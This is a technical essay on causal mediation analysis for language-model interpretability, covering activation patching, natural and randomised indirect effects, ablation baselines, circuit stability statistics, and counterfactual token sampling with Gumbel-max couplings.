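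In an example from Avin and colleagues, the drug AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches in people with AIDS. Patients take antibiotics for pneumonia and painkillers for headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia must then have the value it would have without AZT where it affects antibiotic use, and the value it would have with AZT where it affects survival directly. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their testimony, it has one value along one path and a different value along another. The corresponding question about painkillers has no recanting witness, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

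Formally, a recanting witness is a variable R, other than the treatment, that lies on a selected path from the treatment to the outcome and has another path to the outcome that the researcher has not selected. In a standard mediation problem, it is a mediator–outcome confounder that the treatment affects.

Avin and colleagues prove that when a recanting witness exists, the results of all possible experiments that set whole variables do not determine the path-specific effect. This is true even in the independent-error model. Their proof uses two populations, each with three equally common types of unit:

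| Type | Population 1: R untreated, R treated | Population 2: R untreated, R treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both populations, R is 1 for two thirds of untreated units and one third of treated units, so every experiment gives the same results. But treatment changes R in every unit of the first population and in only a third of the units in the second. A path-specific effect with R as its recanting witness depends on the values R takes in the same unit with and without treatment, so it can differ between the populations. If the effect has no recanting witness, experiments determine it in the independent-error model.

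### Does the residual stream create one for every mediator?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every mediator in a transformer. Let L be the running vector that enters a layer. An attention head in that layer reads L, and L also reaches later layers directly. To isolate the path through the head, L must take its donor value where it enters the head and its receiving value where it bypasses the head, which makes it a recanting witness. The one qualification is that for components that read the token embeddings directly, the witness exists only if we treat the embeddings as a variable separate from the input.

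With L added, the two-equation model becomes L = x, M = 2L and Y = L(m + 1). If the researcher sets L to 0 in the run with x = 1, both M and Y receive the 0, and the output is 0. This gives the total effect. The researcher can also change only the edge from L to M, even though L is a recanting witness. The mediator is then 0 while Y still receives L = 1, so the output is 1.

On a known pair of inputs, even editing whole activations is enough, because ordinary activation patching also gives 1. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns what experiments show about the distributions of variables when the exogenous variables are hidden. In their appendix, Avin and colleagues say the failure arises because no one can hold those variables fixed while comparing the two worlds. But in a deterministic network, a researcher who knows both inputs can compute L(x) and L(x').

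Vaidyanathan and colleagues are therefore right about the structure of transformers, but the effects can still be recovered. They prove that denoising exactly computes the path-specific effect through a component. The residual stream would be an obstacle for someone who had only averages from separate experiments on unknown inputs.

### The interaction term

The more important result of Vaidyanathan and colleagues concerns the interaction, which is the natural indirect effect minus the pure one:

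Interaction = Y(x) − Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x')

In the two-equation model, the interaction is 3 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 2, which is the whole of the natural indirect effect. The total effect of 3 is then the sum of a pure indirect effect of 0, a natural direct effect of 1, and the interaction of 2. Noising includes the interaction in the mediator's effect. A researcher who denoises and attributes the remainder to the direct path includes it in the direct effect instead.

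The recanting witness does not cause this interaction. The interaction is 2 in the original model, where x feeds both equations directly and there is no witness. If L is present and Y = L + m, there is a witness, but the interaction is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0.

The important question is whether the effects of the mediator and its bypass (everything that goes around the mediator) add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is the product of the change in the mediator, the change in the bypass, and the average curvature of the later computation in those two directions. In the two-equation model, the changes are 2 and 1. Increasing m by 1 raises the slope of Y with respect to x by 1, so the curvature is 1 and the interaction is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. The interaction is zero if the mediator or the bypass does not change, or if their effects add.

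They measured the three quantities in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The task is to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. The corrupted prompts replace all the names so that none is repeated. The outcome is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

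| Head | Role in the task | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Interaction | Natural indirect effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the correct name | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | copies the correct name | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | stops other heads from copying the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |

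For L9H6, even the sign of the effect differs between the two methods. Putting its clean activation into a corrupted run helps the model, but so does putting its corrupted activation into a clean run.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe a negative interaction as a pattern of backup compensation, but a negative value alone does not identify which heads are backups. They examined four heads that earlier researchers had labelled as backups that behave like the name-copying heads. All four have negative interactions, but removing the main name-copying heads hardly changes the effect of three of them. A different backup head has a small interaction of −0.07, yet removing the main heads raises its natural indirect effect from 0.05 to 0.31.

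The two indirect effects sometimes rank components in almost the same order. The table gives the rank correlation across the heads of GPT-2 small, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Task | Difference between the paired prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Choosing the unrepeated name | the two names swap places | 0.919 |
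| Gender bias | a small change in wording | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years | the starting year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| Choosing the unrepeated name | new names, with none repeated | 0.509 |

Close pairs of prompts tend to produce small changes in the mediator and its bypass, and therefore small interactions. The two rows for the name task show how much the results depend on the choice of donor. Agreement is even weaker in some larger models, with correlations of 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on the year task in GPT-2 XL.

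Tests on artificial networks can miss the problem. Researchers often evaluate methods on transformers compiled from short programs with Tracr, which stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any mediator and pair of inputs in 99 of 129 such programs.

### Which effect answers the question?

Both indirect effects are exact on a given pair of inputs, so the choice between them depends on the question. The natural indirect effect (0.294 for L9H9) measures how much the model's performance on a clean prompt would drop if a head received corrupted information. The pure indirect effect (2.575 for L9H9) shows whether the head's clean activation is enough to improve a corrupted run.

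Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the pure effect as the one that flows exclusively through the component, but their results show why researchers should not always prefer it. Nine heads in the name task detect repetition or pass on information about it. All nine are in the top 26, the size of the published circuit, when heads are ranked by the natural indirect effect, but only L5H5 remains there when they are ranked by the pure effect. This is because information about repetition has little use when the rest of the network is processing a prompt without any. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to remove it.

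Neither effect predicts what happens when a researcher patches many components together. Patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by about 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The effect of patching the 118 heads outside the circuit depends on whether the circuit is intact. Patching them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44, but patching them when the circuit is already patched raises it by 1.08.

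### Intervention or counterfactual?

Researchers also disagree about what kind of claim a patched run can support. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place activation patching on the middle rung of Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals, because it shows how an edit changes the model's behaviour on average over a set of prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who also include Aaron Mueller, instead define patching as the calculation of a nested counterfactual.

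Joshi and colleagues give an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual question is what the model would have answered in that run if its layer-5 activation had come from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure for answering such a question has three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the exogenous factors behind the observed run.
2. **Action:** change the chosen variable.
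3. **Prediction:** compute the outcome with the exogenous factors unchanged.

They argue that standard patching carries out the action but lacks the structural model needed for the other steps.

A deterministic network with known weights provides that model. The prompt is the only exogenous factor and the researcher already has it, so abduction requires no inference. Running the remaining layers on the same prompt completes the prediction. An interventional query about this prompt therefore has a single answer, which is also the counterfactual answer. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers, and this is one case where it does. They suggest that coupling through the residual stream may be an exception, but the model with L shows that such coupling alone does not make the answers to the two queries differ.

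Their distinction matters more when the claim goes beyond a single prompt. A patch that lowers the average score over many prompts may still raise the score on some of them, so we cannot infer its effect on a particular prompt from the average. A counterfactual claim about a concept, such as the model's representation of a city, also requires knowing which activations carry that concept, and editing a learned direction does not establish this on its own. An exact result for one component also does not rule out that another component could produce the same behaviour.

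Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They compared the rung of evidence each method provides with the rung suggested by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and found that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. They acknowledge that these verbs may be conventional in the field. The count also depends on which rung patching is assigned to. If a patched run on a fixed prompt is counterfactual evidence, a claim about that run may no longer exceed its evidence, but a claim to have found *the* circuit for a behaviour still does.

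## What changes when effects are averaged over many inputs?

A patched run gives the exact effect for one pair of prompts, but researchers usually report an average over hundreds of pairs. That average can depend on whether the donor prompts are matched to the receiving prompts or drawn at random.

### The prompt background as a common cause

Suppose the treatment A is a feature of the prompt, such as the operation in an arithmetic question, and takes the value 0 or 1. As before, the prompt background W is a common cause of M(0) and Y(1, m), so the two are independent given all of W but generally dependent across a set of prompts.

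Conditioning on a coarser label than W does not generally restore independence. Researchers often generate prompts from templates, which are fixed wordings with gaps for names or numbers. Prompts from the same template still contain different numbers. If those numbers affect both the activation and the output, M(0) and Y(1, m) remain dependent within the template.

This dependence causes no problem if the researcher computes every effect separately for each prompt. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2020) includes a table of potential outcomes for eight imaginary students and a college preparation programme. The mediator is self-awareness and the outcome is a readiness score from 0 to 10. The average natural direct and indirect effects are 0.5 and 1.125, although the direct effect is −2 for one student and the indirect effect is 0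 for two others.

For a deterministic network, a researcher can compute the natural effect for each prompt and average the results. Assumptions become necessary when the researcher has only ordinary runs, without interventions, or takes donor activations from other prompts.

### Three constructions

Three invented examples show what can then go wrong. W, U1 and U2 are fair random bits, and a separate coin toss determines A.

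In the *flip construction*, the feature reverses the activation:

M(0) = W

M(1) = 1 − W

Y(a, m) = a if m = W, and 0 otherwise

In an ordinary run with A = 1, the activation never equals W, so the output is always 0. A matched patch inserts M(0), which equals W, so the output becomes 1 on every prompt and the true value of E[Y(1, M(0))] is 1. If the donor is instead a random prompt with A = 0, its activation equals the receiving prompt's W half the time, so the average output is 0.5.

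Someone with data only from ordinary runs could apply the mediation formula, which combines outcomes under A = 1 with mediator frequencies under A = 0. Every observed outcome under A = 1 is 0, so the formula gives 0. Both activation values occur under both treatments, so positivity holds over the whole dataset and the formula is defined. Its result is wrong because of ordinary mediator–outcome confounding by W.

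In the *two-slot construction*, each prompt has two slots that contain the bits U1 and U2:

M(1) = U1

M(0) = U2

Y(1, m) = 1 if m = U2, and 0 otherwise

Y(0, m) = 0

An attention head might copy the bit in the first slot under one instruction and the bit in the second slot under another. When A = 1, the later layers compute whether the copied bit equals the bit in the second slot.

M(1) depends only on U1 and Y(1, m) depends only on U2, so they are independent, and Y(0, m) is constant. Every independence in the single-world model therefore holds, and even an experimenter who randomised both A and M would find no confounding. The mediation formula gives 0.5, because in ordinary runs with A = 1 the two slots agree half the time whatever the activation is. But a matched donor always supplies U2, so the true average is 1. U2 is a cross-world confounder, like the patients' type at the North clinic.

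In the *split construction*, there are two kinds of prompt:

- If W = 0, then M(a) = a, and the output is always 0.
- If W = 1, then M is always 0, and Y(a, m) = m.

The feature changes the activation on only half the prompts, and the output depends on the activation only on the other half. So no prompt has an indirect effect, and matched patching correctly gives zero in both directions.

Researchers have proposed rules similar to those in the first two constructions, which compare an activation with the input. For example, *The Hydra Effect* gives a toy model of self-repair in which a backup term is zero when an activation equals the input and equals the input otherwise.

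### Randomised interventional effects

Epidemiologists who want to avoid assuming cross-world independence often replace each patient's own mediator value with a random draw. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) traces the idea to Robins in 2003 and identifies a 2014 definition by VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins as the most widely adopted.

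Let G(a') be a random draw from the distribution of M(a') among units with the same covariates C. Given C, the draw is independent of the unit's own potential outcomes. The randomised interventional indirect effect is

E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

and the corresponding direct effect is

E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))].

Both terms of the indirect effect use a random draw of the mediator, even the term where the draw comes from the mediator's distribution under the matching treatment. The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(0, G(0))], which can differ from the ordinary total effect. In the flip construction, with no covariates, this sum is 0.5, although the feature has no total effect on any prompt.

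The random draw makes the mediator independent of Y(1, m), so researchers no longer have to assume that independence. They can even estimate these effects when the treatment affects a mediator–outcome confounder L, provided that they have measured L and the other confounders:

E[Y(a, G(a'))] = Σ_c Σ_m Σ_l E[Y | a, l, m, c] P(l | a, c) P(m | a', c) P(c)

The formula uses the distribution of L under a and the distribution of the mediator under a', so, unlike natural effects in general, it doesn't require the joint distribution of L(a) and L(a').

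The table compares the quantities in the three constructions, with no covariates.

| Quantity | Flip | Two-slot | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[Y(1)], ordinary runs | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E[Y(1, M(0))], matched donors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E[Y(1, G(0))], random donors with A = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mediation formula for E[Y(1, M(0))] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E[Y(1, G(1))], random donors with A = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
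| Average natural indirect effect | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Randomised interventional indirect effect | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The randomised effect is zero in the flip and two-slot constructions even though an indirect effect exists, and it is nonzero in the split construction even though there is no indirect effect.

### Miles's criticism

Miles objects that a randomised effect may not describe mediation. On his account, a mediator carries an effect for an individual if changing the treatment changes the mediator, and that change changes the outcome. He proposes the *sharp null criterion*, which requires a measure of indirect effects to be zero whenever no individual has an indirect effect. The average natural indirect effect meets this criterion because it is defined as the average of individual indirect effects.

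The randomised effect fails it in the split construction. G(1) is 1 half the time, because half the prompts have M(1) = 1. The output responds to the activation only on the other half. A random draw can therefore pair an activation of 1 from the first half with a prompt from the second, which gives an average effect of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a share q of the prompts has W = 1, the effect is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half.

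If W is measured, including it in C avoids the problem, because the draw then comes from prompts with the same W. This remedy fails in Miles's counterexamples. In one, the treatment affects a mediator–outcome confounder, and drawing the mediator conditional on that confounder does not help. In another, there is no such confounder and all the single-world independences hold, but cross-world independence fails. In both, the outcome is binary and the randomised effect can come arbitrarily close to −1/4 or 1/4, although nobody has an indirect effect.

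VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen argued in 2017 that this could happen only in very unusual settings, where no one has both a mediator that responds to treatment and an outcome that responds to the mediator. Miles replies that ruling out such settings requires an extra assumption. He also proves that the randomised effect can have the wrong sign even when some people have both responses.

A variant of the split construction shows how. Suppose the prompts are of three kinds:

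- On 40% of prompts, M(a) = a and the output is always 0.
- On 40%, M is always 0 and the output is 1 − m.
- On 20%, M(a) = a and the output is m.

The natural indirect effect is +1 on the last group and 0 on the others, so its average is +0.2. Under random draws, G(1) is 1 with probability 0.6 and G(0) is always 0. Raising m from 0 to 1 changes the average output by 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The randomised effect is therefore 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12, although no prompt has a negative indirect effect.

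The randomised and natural effects are equal if the treatment and mediator do not interact, on average, within groups defined by C and M(0). This condition may not hold in neural networks, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured large interactions in GPT-2 small.

Miles does not dismiss randomised effects, which compare two policies that each set the treatment and then assign mediator values at random. His example compares two drug regimens for HIV patients in Nigeria. The mediator is adherence to treatment, and the outcome is virologic failure, meaning the virus remains detectable above a threshold. The estimated effect was 0.0014 and was not statistically significant. If that were the true value, then with everyone on the same regimen, the risk of failure would be 0.14 percentage points higher when adherence levels were drawn from one regimen's distribution than from the other's. This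 could be true even if the regimen did not affect any patient's outcome through adherence.

Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart make a related distinction between explaining a total effect and asking about hypothetical interventions. They recommend natural effects for the first. A researcher can use matched patching to explain the total effect in a network and to count the prompts on which the natural indirect effect is nonzero.

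### What different kinds of patching estimate

The table matches common procedures to these effects. This correspondence is inferred from the definitions, and interpretability papers do not usually state it.

| Procedure | Replacement activation | Average after patching | Closest estimand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched patching | same background, other value of A | E[Y(1, M(0))] | natural effect |
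| Shuffling within templates | random prompt from the same template, with A = 0 | E[Y(1, G(0))], with C the template | randomised effect given the template |
| Shuffling over the dataset | any random prompt with A = 0 | E[Y(1, G(0))], with no covariates | randomised effect |
| Resample ablation | any random prompt, often whatever its value of A | like the previous row, but with draws from all prompts | randomised analogue |
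| Mean ablation | average activation | E[Y(1, average of M)] | neither |

The first three rows differ only in how closely the donor must resemble the receiving prompt. If C contains the whole background, the only possible draw is M(0), so the randomised effect equals the natural effect.

Ablation studies also differ from the definition of a randomised effect in their baseline. They usually compare a patched run with an ordinary run, so they compute E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, G(0))], whereas the randomised effect starts from E[Y(1, G(1))]. The ablation result is therefore the sum of two parts:

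{E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, G(1))]} + {E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]}

The first term in braces is the effect of shuffling activations between prompts that have the same value of A, and the second is the randomised interventional effect. In the split construction they are −0.25 and +0.25, so they cancel and the ablation result happens to be correct. Denoising with shuffled donors gives an incorrect result for the same network, E[Y(0, G(1))] − E[Y(0)] = 0.25. A control run with random donors that have the same value of A would measure how much of an ablation result comes from shuffling alone.

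Mean ablation depends on how the network responds to an activation that may not occur on any prompt. In the flip construction, the average of M(0) is 0.5, which equals neither possible value of W, so the output is 0. If the output under A = 1 were instead 1 − |m − W|, mean ablation would give 0.5, but every ordinary, matched and shuffled run would be unchanged because the two rules agree at m = 0 and m = 1. If the output on each prompt is a linear function of the activation, mean ablation gives the same average output as using random donors from the distribution used to compute the mean. Otherwise the two can differ by any amount.

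*The Hydra Effect* (2023) is an early example of resample ablation at scale. It studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing a layer's output with that layer's output on 15 other prompts from the dataset. Averaged over these replacements, the ablated layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer fell to about zero, but the result varied substantially between donor prompts. The paper concluded that the method needs a fairly large number of donors.

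They call the change in output the "total effect" of the ablation because they treat the layer's activation as the cause. If the whole prompt is the treatment, the same number with its sign reversed is the natural indirect effect for that pair of prompts. The change in output also includes any compensation by later layers. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

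### Comparing matched and shuffled donors

A researcher can measure how much cross-world dependence matters by patching the same prompts twice:

1. Prepare pairs of prompts that differ only in A.
2. Store each pair's donor activation, M(0).
3. Patch each receiving prompt with its own donor activation and average the outputs.
4. Shuffle the donor activations among the pairs, patch again and average the outputs. Repeat this for several shuffles.
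5. Subtract the shuffled average from the matched one.

Both averages use the same receiving prompts and the same donor activations. Only the pairing differs, so the subtraction estimates

E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(1, G(0))].

For an activation with values 0 and 1, this difference is the covariance between M(0) and Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), the effect of the activation on the output when A = 1. In the two-slot construction, M(0) is U2, and the effect of the activation is +1 when U2 = 1 and −1 when U2 = 0. The covariance is therefore 0.5, which equals the gap between the true value of 1 and the shuffled value of 0.5.

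Researchers who study people can estimate only the shuffled average unless they have a crossover trial free of carryover, so they have to explore the gap with simulations or bounds. In a network, researchers can measure the gap directly.

The gap can be zero even when M(0) and Y(1, m) are dependent, for example when the activation has the same effect on every prompt. A large gap can also occur when matched patching has worked. An attention head that copies a name will carry the wrong name when its donor comes from another prompt, which makes the output worse. The gap then shows that the head carries information specific to each prompt. Shuffling within templates would show how much of the gap is due to differences between templates.

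### Stating what the average covers

Asiaee argues that researchers who report an average should also state the distribution D from which they draw inputs and the distribution Π from which they draw interventions. The reported quantity is then the expected score when the input is drawn from D and the intervention from Π, independently of each other.

In the first of Asiaee's two main examples, activation patching, the input is a pair of clean and corrupted prompts, so the donor comes with the receiving prompt and can be matched to it. The second example tests whether a simplified network behaves like the original. There the donor is part of the intervention, so it is drawn independently of the receiving input. The patching example can therefore give a natural effect, while the second uses random donors. A description of D and Π should specify how the researcher pairs donors with receiving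 prompts.

An experiment on a small network that recognises handwritten digits shows how much the choice of Π can matter. Asiaee used several methods to reduce a hidden layer from 512 units to 256. Each test took two images and, for each retained unit, replaced its activation on one image with its activation on the other with probability p. The score was the share of tests in which the original and reduced networks still predicted the same digit.

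| Method of reduction | Agreement at p = 0.1 | Agreement at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units using learned linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Remove units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With 95% confidence, Asiaee could certify agreement of at least 0.90 for all three methods at p = 0.1, but for none at p = 0.5. Someone who reported only "fidelity", without stating p, could use either set of results.

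The average also has sampling error, even though every run is exact. For a score between 0 and 1, and a sample size n fixed in advance, the Hoeffding bound guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence therefore requires 738 independent pairs. This guarantee does not hold if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small that selects the unrepeated name, certifying that patching recovers at least 90% of the clean behaviour took 1,875 pairs with a sequence based on the Hoeffding bound and 102 with one that adapts to the variance of the scores.

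These results concern a clipped score. Asiaee divides the improvement from a patch by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, then sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Clipping keeps the score within the range that the guarantees require, but it changes the average. If a patch recovered 50% of the behaviour on half the prompts and made it worse by the same amount on the other half, the mean recovery would be 0, but the clipped mean would be 0.25. A high clipped average is therefore not evidence that a component never does harm.

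Asiaee also recommends correcting for multiple comparisons when a researcher scans many components and reports the best one, but acknowledges that none of this shows that the chosen score captures the mechanism of interest.

### How much do effects vary between prompts?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit search as estimating averages. They define a connection's importance as the mean effect of patching it over the *joint* distribution of clean and corrupted prompts. Using shuffled donors instead of matched ones changes this joint distribution but not the separate distributions of clean and corrupted prompts, so the two choices define different importance scores.

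The researchers computed exact effects for individual pairs in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they approximated the effects by attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They describe the exact effects as highly variable and conclude that a connection's importance is not fixed.

That conclusion is right about single prompts, but a standard deviation of half the mean does not make an average hard to estimate. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error would be about 5% of the mean. The larger difficulty is turning the averages into a circuit, because small errors can move many connections across the cut-off for inclusion.

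To measure this, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement (bootstrapping) and used each one to search for a circuit. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the index was 0.561. It was higher when they instead generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 under bootstrapping for calling a circuit stable.

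All these circuits came from gradient approximations, because exact patching of every connection would have taken too much compute. The figure of 0.561 therefore combines variation between prompts with approximation error, and does not show how stable the circuits would be if they were based on exact effects.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a larger and newer model, also show that changing only the replacement activation can change the circuit. On a task about completing a range of years, the search found 28 connections with mean activations and 16 with activations from corrupted prompts. The Jaccard index was 0.571, which is 16/28, so the larger circuit must contain all of the smaller one. With "mean-positional" activations, the search found 33 connections, and the index of 0.298 implies that only 14 of them were among the original 28. On subject–verb agreement, the choice between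 mean and corrupted activations made little difference. The circuits had 24 and 25 connections, with 24 in common.

The strength of the corruption matters too. In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits was most variable at an amplitude of about 0.2. Changing the amplitude changes the set of donor activations, and therefore the effect being measured, so more data would not remove all of the disagreement between circuits.

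## What changes when tokens are sampled or the hardware is nondeterministic?

When a language model generates text, separate software called the sampler usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The sampler's random numbers are a new exogenous variable. The hardware can add another, because it may round the same sum differently between runs.

The effect depends on where the randomness enters. Sampling does not affect an outcome the researcher reads before sampling. If the outcome is a sampled token, average effects are still determined, but claims about individual tokens depend on how the sampler works. If the mediator is sampled text, cross-world independence no longer holds trivially, although the researcher can usually guarantee it.

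### Before and after the sampler

Most patching studies measure a logit or a probability, which the network computes before the sampler acts. If the mediator is an activation in the same forward pass, sampling adds no randomness to the measurement, and the effect on a given pair of prompts is the same exact number as in a network without a sampler.

The outcome can instead be the token itself. Suppose Y is 1 if the sampler chooses "is" after "The manager" and 0 otherwise. For a fixed prompt, the population now consists of repeated runs, and the average of Y is the probability that the network assigns to "is". If this probability is 0.9 in an ordinary run and 0.6 after patching, the average natural indirect effect is 0.3. A researcher who can read the probabilities does not need to sample. Drawing 100 tokens in each condition would give the same answer on average, but with a standard error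 of almost 6 percentage points. For long answers, sampling is usually the only practical option, because there are too many possible texts to add up their probabilities.

### Would this token have changed?

Averages do not determine what would have happened in a single run. Suppose a patch changes the probabilities of tokens A, B and C from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and we want to know whether it would have changed the token sampled in an ordinary run. The answer depends on how the runs with and without the patch share their randomness, which probability theorists call a coupling.

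With independent random numbers, the two runs produce the same token with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34, so the chance of a change is 0.66. Most of this comes from sampling the token again, since even a patch that did nothing would change the token with probability 0.62.

Inverse-transform sampling uses one random number u between 0 and 1. The sampler lays the tokens end to end along this interval, giving each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token at position u. If both runs use the same u, the chance that the token changes depends on the order of the tokens. In the order A, B, C, token A covers 0 to 0.5 before the patch and 0 to 0.3 after it, while C covers 0.8 to 1 both times. The token changes only when u is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the chance of a change is 0.2. In the order A, C, B, the patch also moves C from 0.5 to 0.7 down to 0.3 to 0.5. The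 token then changes from A to C when u is between 0.3 and 0.5, and from C to B when u is between 0.5 and 0.7, so the chance of a change is 0.4.

Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, which means computing g = −log(−log u) for a random u between 0 and 1. The sampler adds g to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This gives every token exactly the right probability. Write p for the probabilities before the patch and q for those after it. If both runs use the same Gumbel numbers, token i wins both times with probability

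1 / Σ_j max(p_j / p_i, q_j / q_i)

because it must beat every rival j in whichever run is less favourable to it. The result is 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 1/6 for C. These add up to about 0.77, so the chance of a change is about 0.23.

| How the two runs share randomness | Chance that the token changes |
|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | 0.66 |
| Same Gumbel numbers | 0.23 |
| Same u, order A, B, C | 0.20 |
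| Same u, order A, C, B | 0.40 |

All four methods reproduce both sets of probabilities, so we could not tell them apart from separate runs, however much text we collected. As at the North and South clinics, the two distributions do not determine which values go together, so without an assumption about the coupling, the chance could be anything from 0.2 to 1.

Unlike an epidemiologist, a researcher can read the sampler's code to find out which rule it uses. But the answer then depends partly on the sampler. Reordering the vocabulary can double the chance of a change without altering the network.

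### Gumbel-max models

Oberst and Sontag (2019) proposed Gumbel-max sampling as a causal model for medicine in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They wanted to check a computer-generated treatment policy by examining how individual sepsis patients would have fared under it. But the outcome probabilities under every treatment, even if fully known, do not determine these counterfactuals.

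In their example, a patient has probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 of ending up in states 1 to 4, and ends up in state 2. Another treatment would have changed the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Under inverse-transform sampling in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the patient would then have ended up in state 3. If states 3 and 4 swap places in the order, the patient would have ended up in state 4. The first result is odd, because the other treatment makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before.

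Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Under this condition, an intervention can change outcome i to outcome j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. They prove that the Gumbel-max model satisfies the condition. When there are only two outcomes, the condition implies monotonicity, which means that an intervention that makes one outcome more likely on average never switches an individual from that outcome to the other.

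In the three-token example, the patch multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 0.6, 1.67 and 1. Under stability, a sampled B must therefore remain B, a sampled C can change only to B, and a sampled A can change to B or C. The table gives the joint probabilities under shared Gumbel numbers.

| Token without the patch | A with the patch | B with the patch | C with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
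| A | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| B | 0 | 0.300 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.033 | 0.167 |

Both inverse-transform orders also satisfy the condition for this patch. Without stability, the probability of a change could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. Stability narrows that range to 0.2–0.4 but does not determine a value within it. The figure of 0.23 comes from the Gumbel distribution, so stability alone does not justify it.

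*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the model also always raises the counterfactual probability of the observed token. Here the patch leaves the probability of C at 0.2, but if the sampler drew C in the ordinary run, the model gives C a probability of 0.167 / 0.2 = 0.83 in the patched run.

In *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021) use another rule, which requires interventions and outcomes to be ordered so that a stronger intervention never leads to a lower outcome. They stress that analysts must judge whether such an assumption is reasonable in their domain. It suits a risk factor and the severity of a disease, but tokens have no obvious order of this kind.

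### Counterfactual versions of a text

Two groups applied Gumbel-max models to language models in 2024. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) build the Gumbel numbers into the sampler. Their program stores the state of the random number generator at every step. To find how a text would have continued after a different word, it changes the word and generates the rest with the original numbers for each step. Restarting from the same seed would not work, because the first new token would receive the numbers originally used to choose the first token of the response.

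Chatzi and colleagues tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models by changing one token in each of 4,000 responses. Continuations that reused the original random numbers were closer to the original responses than continuations with fresh ones, but they could still diverge after a small change. In one story, renaming the captain from Lyra to Maeve left the opening the same but changed the ending from sad to happy.

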